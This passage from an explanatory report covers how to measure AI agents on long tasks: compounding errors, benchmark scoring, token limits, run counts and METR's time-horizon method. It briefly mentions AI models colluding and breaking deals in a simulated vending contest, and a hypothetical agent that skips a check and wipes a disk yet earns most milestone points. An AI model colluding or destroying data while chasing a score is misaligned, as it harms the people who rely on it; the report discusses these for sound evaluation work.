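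We also can't be sure that the hazard falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose the hazard is 1% a minute for half the tasks and 10% a minute for the rest. Average success on ten-minute tasks is then 64%. If we assume a single constant hazard and extrapolate to an hour, we get 7%, but the true average is 28% because nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks.

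Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kinds METR and Hamilton fitted cannot rule out a hazard that rises during a task. But running each task more than once can help. With a constant hazard, two runs of the same task both succeed with probability e^(−λ*t*) × e^(−λ*t*) = e^(−2λ*t*), which is the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. If both runs succeed more often than one run does on a task twice as long, the average hazard rises within tasks.

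Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's published runs. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the runs suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and none of ten frontier models showed a clear rise on tasks that people had actually been timed on. These results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that repeated runs are independent. Even a clear rise could mean only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. To settle this, evaluators would have to test the same task at several lengths.

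### Catching mistakes

An engineer who mistypes a table's name usually sees an error message and types it again. If a model catches a share *c* of its slips, the chance that a step ends up wrong falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), so its effective reliability is

*p*′ = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

With *p* = 0.98 and *c* = 0.75, this gives 1 − 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.995. Success over 100 steps rises from 13% to 61%, and the task length the model completes half the time rises from 34 steps to 138. The model makes errors as often as before, but only a quarter go uncorrected, so it can complete tasks about four times as long at the same success rate.

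A model with nothing to check its work against would probably catch fewer than 75% of its errors. *The Horizon Gap* cites a 2025 comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside feedback, while the strongest model corrected 16.7%. The strongest model may have corrected a smaller share because the few errors it still made were the hardest to notice. At those rates, success over 100 steps would rise from 13% to only 23% or 19%. Checking can also introduce errors. If the model in the example caught 75% of its slips but also spoiled 1% of its correct steps, its success over 100 steps would be less than 25%, not 61%.

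Outside feedback works better, as VAL's error messages did for o1-preview, and training can also improve recovery. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) trained models that act in physical or simulated surroundings to make a new plan after a mistake. They succeeded on 39% of tasks with up to ten subtasks, compared with 24% for a model that had learned only from examples. On longer tasks, the rates were 29% and 14%. The relative gain is larger on the longer tasks, as expected from the formula, although the method combined several changes to the training.

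Software can also catch slips by asking for each step several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave every move of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle to separate model calls and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of any other. If there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

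When *p* = 0.98 and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in six million steps. The system completed more than a million moves without an error, using relatively small models that didn't reason in writing. The researchers had defined the steps in advance, so the result is about execution, not planning.

Voting fails if the model usually gives the same wrong answer. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the winning strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. Errors were rare on most moves, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 pieces a side, which takes 288 moves, in 96% of attempts, but it never solved the puzzle with 15, which takes only 255. No single value of *p* could produce that result. When GPT-5.2 also worked out several moves ahead and the vote counted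 its overlapping predictions, it solved both sizes every time.

Average step reliability is therefore a poor predictor of success on a long task. A model that gets 254 steps right 99.9% of the time and the remaining step right 1% of the time averages 99.5% per step. With that average, *p*ⁿ gives a 29% chance of completing all 255 steps, but the true chance is below 1%.

### When one error leads to another

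Sinha and colleagues found that step reliability also falls as a task goes on, even when every step is equally easy. In their running-sum task, the cause could have been the growing amount of text or the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, they replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its last total, even if that total was wrong.

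With an error-free history, the largest models without written reasoning were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

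Written reasoning stopped earlier errors from lowering later accuracy in the models tested. Qwen3 models with written reasoning were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Models without written reasoning also did better when they were shown only the most recent turns. Asking models to recheck their earlier work helped less, because they made new arithmetic errors or ran out of space.

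To see whether self-conditioning matters outside the laboratory task, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They found something like it in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates, since a reader has to judge why an agent kept repeating itself.

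Different parts of the same step can fail at very different rates. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in sequence without written reasoning. The model had to number each record, add two figures and flag any code it had already seen. In 20 runs it never misnumbered a record, but its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. The numbering did go wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. In another experiment, Serval changed one number in the model's earlier output by ten, and the model kept counting from the wrong number in every run. An exact reminder before each record restored the right count within two steps.

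Deleting old text, the obvious remedy, can also cause failures. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard scrambling function, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. On one provider's service, 34 runs produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were correct. Another 71 runs produced none, although some of these were test runs that the researchers had stopped. When the software removed the model's earlier reasoning, its success rate collapsed. In the running-sum task, a model needs to remember only the last total, but to compute MD5 it had to keep track of four large numbers and its place in a long procedure. The company database is more like the MD5 task, because an agent that loses its early notes may forget the billing program.

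Newer models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, can build working 3D worlds in code. On one group of tasks, Astra's score at 13 stages was roughly a fifth of its score on short tasks. Its score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold, so part of the drop came from the software around the model.

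### Is compounding error fatal?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used the same arithmetic to argue that language models have no future in their present form. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he assumes that each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Training can reduce *e*, but LeCun argues that only a different kind of model can remove the problem.

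If *e* were one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models often write correct answers of that length. A forum reply, *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, treats the success of step-by-step reasoning as enough to refute LeCun's argument. That success does refute the argument if *e* is about one in a thousand, but LeCun could answer that the true *e* is much smaller, so the assumptions behind the formula need examining too.

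One assumption is that every token carries a similar risk of error. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and that the others become easier to predict as the text grows. If a longer answer adds few consequential choices, its chance of being right need not fall exponentially. They also argue that errors differ from one attempt to the next, so a majority vote across attempts can remove them. Checker Jumping is a counterexample to this last claim, because the models repeated the same wrong moves.

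The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). But if errors aren't independent, models don't necessarily do better. Self-conditioning makes errors more likely after the first one, and *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks fell faster than independent errors would predict, typically between 10 and 300 items.

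The assumption that matters most is that a model can never return to a correct path. Suppose that it leaves the path with probability *e* at each step and, once off it, returns with probability *r*. If *q* is the chance of being on the path now, the chance after the next step is *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*r*. In the long run this settles at

*r* / (*r* + *e*).

With *e* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.5, the model is on the path 96% of the time, however long the task is. Setting *r* = 0 gives LeCun's formula again. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) says that the algebra is sound, but that we still need to find out whether real systems meet its conditions.

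Real tasks contain both recoverable and irreversible errors. An agent can copy a damaged table again, but it can't recover a wiped disk that had no backup. LeCun's formula describes irreversible errors well, and any system that keeps risking them will eventually fail, whether or not it is autoregressive. A forecast should therefore focus on how often these errors occur and how many opportunities for them a task contains.

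### Telling a planning failure from an execution failure

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. To trace a failed run back to its cause, an evaluator should record:

- the plan before the first action, and each later version together with the event that prompted the change;
- every action and its result, with the model's account of the situation next to the true state;
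- the first step at which the run went wrong, separately from later steps that only inherited the error;
- whether the agent noticed and repaired the error, and the last point at which it could still have succeeded.

Comparing the agent's plan with its actions shows whether the agent never planned a missing step or planned it and then skipped it. The recorded results show whether the agent ignored a reason to revise the plan.

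In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a low plan score suggests a planning problem, while a high plan score with low success in practice suggests an execution problem. A language model grades the plans, so evaluators should check a sample of its grades. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) offers usable labels for the errors, such as missing information, stopping too early, repeating a step and taking an action that contradicts the model's reasoning.

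A single step can contain several errors. Serval's first scoring program gave each line only one label, chosen by a fixed order of priority, so a wrong record number could hide a wrong sum on the same line. Serval then rescored every step with a separate mark for each part. Pai and Xian went further in tracing a wrong answer to its source. They inserted a run's first error into an otherwise correct computation and calculated the resulting answer. If that answer matches the model's, the first error is enough to explain the failure.

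If the record doesn't show what caused a failure, the evaluator can rerun the task and change one thing at a time. Sinha and colleagues gave the agent a correct plan, which shows how much of the failure remains when the agent doesn't have to plan. Oota and colleagues kept the agent's own plan and had software enforce it, which shows how much the agent lost by departing from it. The evaluator can also correct the first error and let the run continue to see whether the agent would have managed the rest. Each version needs several runs, because one success after a change could be luck.

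## Designing and scoring a test of a long operation

The company could test whether an agent can move its order database by building a copy of its systems, letting the agent try, and inspecting the result. Before the test starts, the company has to decide when the job counts as done, how long the agent may take, how much credit to give a half-finished migration, and how many attempts to run. The same performance can get very different scores depending on these decisions.

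### The end state and the surroundings

Designers start by writing the goal as facts about the end state, as in a PDDL task file, because a program can't check a statement as general as "the database has been moved". For that goal, the facts could be that every order is on the new server, that every program that handles orders uses that server, and that the old disk is blank. Designers also have to build a test environment in which those facts can become true.

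*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) shows how much work it takes to build a test of a long operation. It consists of 108 tasks on a desktop computer, and the median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by reading the company's rules, collecting receipts from an email account and a bank, and filling in an old-fashioned web form. An email that arrives during the work changes the task, and the agent must ask the user about an inconsistency in the records. The designers built 31 websites for such tasks because live sites change their layout and block automated visitors. A language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts.

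Two people then completed each task, and several agents attempted it. These trials can expose correct solutions the scoring program would reject and shortcuts it would accept. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the program checks only the places along the way, a driving route will pass.

The test environment also determines which ability the test measures. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 questions about a retail business that an agent can answer only by calling tools. The agent has to search for the tools it needs among 1,665, and every question takes at least five different calls. A harder version replaces some of the tools that lead to the answer with substitutes that return an error, a useless value (such as a refund status of "tuna") or the answer to a slightly different question. There is always at least one way left to reach the answer.

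GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the questions when nothing was blocked. Its score fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. With 327 questions, the sampling error on each figure is at most about 5.5 percentage points, which is too small to explain the drop. The agents had most trouble when a tool failed without an error message or when the alternative route was long. The ordinary version mainly tests whether an agent can find a plan, while the blocked version also tests whether it notices when the plan stops working.

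### Limits on tokens, steps and money

An agent that runs out of tokens scores zero, the same as one that never found an approach. To measure how often this matters, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models far larger token budgets than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increased scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs that evaluators already test with large budgets, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

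To see whether a limit is holding a model back, an evaluator can look at how fast the score is still rising when the tokens run out. If *y*(*B*) is the score with a budget of *B* tokens, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million has *g* ≈ 10, so the limit is clearly too low to show what it can do. They treat a value below 1 as a plateau. A plateau under one set-up doesn't rule out gains under another, with different tools or several shorter attempts.

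Limits on the number of steps are harder to interpret, because a step can contain one action or many. On OSWorld 2.0, where the limit was 500 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of 190 when it could take only one action per step. When it could take several actions per step, it used 103 steps but made 482 tool calls, and it completed slightly more tasks. GPT-5.5 scored about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, so these limits did not cause its failures.

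A tight limit can still be useful. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cybersecurity tasks so that it can compare models from different years, though it says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what the newest ones can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. Evaluators therefore need a fixed budget to measure a trend and a generous one to estimate current ability. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of score against budget.

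Designers should also decide in advance how to count runs that never finish. In Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, the success rate was 62% among runs that produced an answer, but would be 20% if runs without one counted as failures. A run that hits the token limit is a failure under the rules of the test, but a run cut short by a server crash provides no evidence about the model.

### What the score leaves out

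The simplest score is all-or-nothing. It measures what the company cares about, but it gives the same zero to an agent that never found the database and to one that missed a single billing program. Designers of long tests therefore add milestones, intermediate points that they score separately. OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 per task and checks them all against the final state of the computer, not in a fixed order, so an agent can take its own route. Ordinary programs do most of the checking. Language models judge matters such as whether an email is appropriate, and their judgments account for 11.5% of the total score.

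The two ways of scoring give very different impressions of the same runs:

| Model on OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

Opus 4.8 finished about a fifth of the tasks, so its partial score of 54.8% could mislead a reader who sees it alone. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial score and five points behind on completion. With 108 tasks, the scores are too uncertain for either gap to settle which model is better. The difference between partial score and completion is much larger than that uncertainty, and it grows with task length. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes, even though their partial scores on the longest tasks stayed high.

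Similar average partial scores can also come from very different sets of runs. In an analysis of one run per task, GPT-5.5 got no credit on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 got none on 31%. Their averages were nearly equal because Opus 4.7 got more credit on the tasks where it got any.

The gap between pass rate and completion rate, which measures how close each run came to a full solution, has persisted in newer models. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) lists results on 30 programming tasks. In November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 40% of them (interval 24% to 56%) and had a completion rate of 80.9%. In the September table, GPT-6 Astra had a higher completion rate, 82.2%, but passed only 28%.

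Milestone scoring can even give a high score to an agent that does serious damage. Suppose the company awards one point each for finding the programs, setting up the server, copying the tables, adding the late orders, comparing the copies, switching over, and wiping the old disk. An agent that skips the comparison and wipes the disk after a faulty copy could still earn five of the seven points, even though it has destroyed the company's orders. An agent that stopped after the faulty copy would score lower but leave everything recoverable. Designers can withhold credit for the wipe until the comparison has passed, or report damage separately. OSWorld 2.0 checks some of its tasks for side effects, such as publishing a secret key along with a project's code.

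Scores are comparable only if the test conditions are the same. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold tested on the official OSWorld 2.0 tasks with the official scoring program. But its agent could type commands as well as click, while most of the official baselines rely on the graphical interface. A different language model also played the user and judged the open-ended parts. A higher score might come from any of these changes.

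Some operations have no natural end, so test designers score them with a continuous measure such as money. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Ordering stock and setting prices are each easy, so the test was meant to isolate the ability to keep acting sensibly for a long time. The agents of early 2025 often got worse as the run went on. Its successor, described on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers. The score is an average over five runs.

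A score in dollars is hard to interpret without a reference. Andon Labs, which created both tests, estimated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000 in the year. In a version where three models ran competing machines and could email one another, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That balance isn't comparable to the $63,000 because competitors who undercut one another leave less profit for everyone. A simple program playing under the same rules is a better reference. *AutoVend* (2026), which gives one agent 20 machines and a shared warehouse, includes a program that restocks by fixed rules. Four of the five agents tested did worse than this program.

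Average earnings also depend heavily on exceptional runs. If four runs make $1,000 each and the fifth makes $46,000, the average is $10,000, which is far from what any run made. Evaluators should publish the individual results.

### Steps that the agent never reaches

Suppose the migration has five stages and an agent has a 60% chance of completing each one if the earlier ones went right. Only 13% of runs will reach the last stage (0.6⁴), so ten runs will test it once or twice on average. About 8% of runs will succeed overall, and there is a 45% chance that none of the ten will. The evaluator would then know that the agent usually fails, but almost nothing about whether it can switch the programs over and wipe the right disk. If the next generation fixes a weakness in the second stage, its score could rise sharply, and the evaluator would have had no warning from the old test.

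AISI ran into this problem with Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial equipment. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete the simulation, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the office part of the network. Its failure didn't show that it was bad at handling the industrial part. A newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

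OSWorld 2.0 deals with this by sorting failures after the run. For each kind of difficulty in a task, such as contradictory records, reviewers note whether the agent handled it, was blocked by it, or left it untested because it failed earlier for another reason or took a shortcut past it. This keeps evaluators from assuming the agent lacks an ability that the run didn't test, but that ability still hasn't been measured.

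Evaluators can get that measurement by starting the agent midway. For example, they can set up the system as it should look after stage three, give the agent the notes it would need, and test stage four directly. Ten attempts at each of the five stages use about the same resources as ten complete runs, and evaluators can multiply the five success rates to estimate the rate for the whole operation. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how realistic the prepared starting points are. An agent that had done the first three stages itself might have left a small error behind, or might remember something useful that isn't in the notes.

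Another remedy is to help the model past an obstacle and record how much help it needed. If the model proposes four next actions at each of three difficult points and an expert picks the best each time, the expert contributes 6 bits of information, because each choice among four options supplies log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If only one option would work at each point, a model choosing at random would get past all three about once in 2⁶ = 64 attempts. Free-form hints are harder to measure this way, since a single sentence can give away the solution. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues proposed versions of both remedies in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), when models completed long operations so rarely that success rates alone gave little information.

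### A worked example with 32 steps

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. The network is easier to attack than most real targets, since nobody defends it and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. The software notified the agent when it had finished the whole task, but gave no feedback on its progress before then.

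| Model | Runs | Average steps | Full completions | 95% interval for completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 10 | 22 | 3 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | – | 6 | 26–88% |

The intervals use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the true success rates compatible with the result. For 3 completions in 10 attempts, the lower limit is about 7%, the rate at which three or more completions would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

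The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and the older version in three of ten, but that is too few runs to tell the two apart. If we assigned the nine successes to the 20 runs at random, one version would get at least three more than the other 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower supports AISI's description of its results as stronger, but the results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence.

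Counting steps gives more information about each run than recording a pass or fail, but the average combines finished and unfinished runs. The earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 in total. Its three complete runs account for 96 of these, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than the average of 16 for Opus 4.6, which never finished. Most of the earlier Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the runs that it finished.

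The seven failures also suggest that the steps weren't equally difficult, though seven runs are weak evidence. If all 32 steps were equally reliable, a 30% completion rate would imply a reliability of about 96.3% per step, and failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. The failed runs lasted about 18 steps on average, which would make sense if the hardest steps came later in the operation.

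AISI's chart of steps against tokens could mislead readers in two ways. The shaded band around each line spans the worst run to the best, so it tends to widen as AISI adds runs, whereas a confidence interval would narrow. Some lines are also based on fewer runs at higher token counts. AISI ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million, so a bend in its line near 10 million may come from the change in the sample.

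More tokens would probably have helped some models. AISI found that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version had levelled off at a high number of steps, while three of the five models they compared were still improving.

### How many runs, and of what

For a single long simulation, more runs are the only way to narrow the interval. With a set of tasks, evaluators can choose between repeating each task and adding new ones. Suppose that there are *T* tasks and *k* runs of each. If σ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, where *p* is the success rate on one task, the variance of the overall score is

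(σ² + *w*/*k*) / *T*.

Repeating runs reduces only *w*. For a model that succeeds 20% of the time on average, σ² and *w* add up to 0.16. If each is 0.08, going from one run per task to five cuts the variance by 40%, while testing five times as many tasks cuts it by 80%. Adding tasks therefore gives a better estimate of how a model does on this kind of work in general, though new tasks cost far more to build. Even a large set leaves considerable uncertainty. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, with an interval of roughly 13% to 28%, and one pass through the set costs about $7,800.

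Repeated runs are necessary, however, for finding out whether a model succeeds reliably or only now and then. Two summaries of the same runs can give opposite impressions here. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, it succeeds at least once in *k* runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and in all of them with probability *p*ᵏ. For five runs this gives:

| Success rate per run | At least once in five | At least twice in five | All five |
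|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 47% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% | 8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 59% |

Evaluators of dangerous abilities have good reason to report the first of these columns, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. The company has one night for its migration, and a department that runs such a job every week needs something close to the last column. A developer can make the same model look nearly perfect or nearly useless by choosing between the columns, so a score should always come with the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

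The calculation has to be done for each task before averaging, because a model that succeeds in half of all runs may solve every task half the time or half the tasks every time. More attempts would help a lot in the first case but not in the second. McFadyen and colleagues therefore separate the share of tasks a model can solve, which they call reach, from its reliability, or how often it solves those tasks. They count a task as within reach if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs, which excludes single lucky successes. The drawback, shown in the middle column, is that a task the model solves 30% of the time would miss this threshold more often than not. In this comparison, newer models improved on reach on all six benchmarks and on reliability on five.

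A model that succeeds in every attempt at a test may still fail under harder conditions. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulation had no human or AI defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, which made the test easier.

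Twelve successes in twelve attempts give an interval of 74% to 100% for the model's success rate. A model at the bottom of that range would complete five runs in a row only about a fifth of the time. To show with the same method that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, an evaluator would need about 370 successes and no failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 370 runs at that price would cost around $62,000. At 15 hours each, they would take more than seven months if run one at a time.

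## Measuring by the time a task takes people

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts. These figures don't show which model did better, because each depends on the tasks used. To make results comparable, METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and applies it to models going back to GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds.

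No single benchmark had both questions easy enough for GPT-2 and questions hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and put them all on one scale by how long they take people, as Second Thoughts explains.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. The model may finish in minutes, and the calculation ignores how long it takes, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A model with this horizon will probably fail some tasks that take a person ten minutes and complete some that take a person ten hours.

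### From test runs to a time horizon

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. METR's first suite had 170. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 were mostly software tasks of between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour research problems in machine learning. A three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task asks for a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules to be inferred from examples.
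2. Time skilled people. METR's testers, called baseliners, knew the subject but had not seen the particular task before. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length, *t*, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the length is one hour. For 21 tasks METR had no timed attempts and relied on its researchers' estimates.
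3. Run each agent about eight times on each task, and count each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the agent has to reach a threshold that represents human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, the threshold is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.
4. Fit a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time.
5. Read off the lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.
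6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling the data.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve. If *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the probability that it completes a task of length *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* = *h*, the fraction is 1/2. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A fitting program chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

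To find the length *t* at which the model succeeds with probability *q*, we rearrange the formula:

*t*(*q*) = *h* × ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^(1/β).

For an 80% success rate, (1 − *q*)/*q* is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

The resampling in step 6 is called a bootstrap. A program draws task families at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each family and the runs within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

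This interval allows for luck in the runs and in the choice of tasks, but not for errors in the human times. Luck in the choice of tasks affects all the models, since a suite that happens to contain easy tasks will make every model's horizon too long, so Kwa and colleagues trust the trend across models more than any single model's value.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

On the first suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These two values are enough to recover the slope:

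4^(1/β) = 289 / 27 ≈ 10.7, so β = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.585.

The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h*/*t*)^β. Doubling the length of a task divides the odds by 2^0.585, or 1.5. The model therefore has even odds on a task of 4 hours 49 minutes and odds of 2 to 3, or a 40% chance, on a task twice as long.

An agent with a constant hazard, the half-life model that Ord proposed in 2025, would behave very differently:

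| Success rate | Length on METR's curve | Length with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| 95% | 1.9 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4.2 min |

The two also differ on long tasks. At four times the 50% horizon, a little over 19 hours, a constant hazard gives a 6% chance of success and METR's curve gives 31%. Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant hazard predicts.

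The data can't support the last row of the table, which implies that a model with a 50% success rate on programming tasks that take a person an afternoon reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person seven seconds. The suite has 66 very short tasks, each run eight times. If one of these tasks were badly worded and the model failed it every time, its success rate on short tasks would drop by 1.5 percentage points, which is enough to keep it below 99%.

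The seven-second result depends mostly on the slope, β. Raising or lowering β by 10% would leave the 50% horizon unchanged, but would change the 80% horizon by roughly a quarter and the 99% horizon by a factor of two or more. Kwa and colleagues say their data are too limited to measure horizons confidently at success rates as high as 95%.

Opus 4.5's slope is doubtful. Its 50% horizon was almost 11 times as long as its 80% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues had found a ratio of between four and six for earlier models. A commenter on the forum page that quotes the estimate calculated that Opus 4.5 had completed only a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. The fitted curve gives success rates of 57% at three hours and 43% at eight. A logistic curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it can't match a rise in success, and the best fit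 is a gentle slope. The rise may be due to chance, because there were few tasks of these lengths, and some of the human times may also have been wrong.

One remedy is to estimate a single slope, β, for all the models instead of a separate one for each. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, took this idea from a METR research note and used it to reanalyse METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. The shared slope predicted results left out of the fitting better than METR's separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. This suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise.

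If the fitted curves for all models share one slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. If that fraction were one fifth and Opus 4.5's 50% horizon stayed at 289 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 58 minutes instead of 27, and its 99% horizon would be 83 seconds instead of 7 seconds. Comparing the 80% horizons from two fitted curves is therefore not enough to show that one model is less reliable than another.

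### What the human times measure

Skilled people can take very different amounts of time to do the same job, depending on what they already know. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real changes to METR's software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

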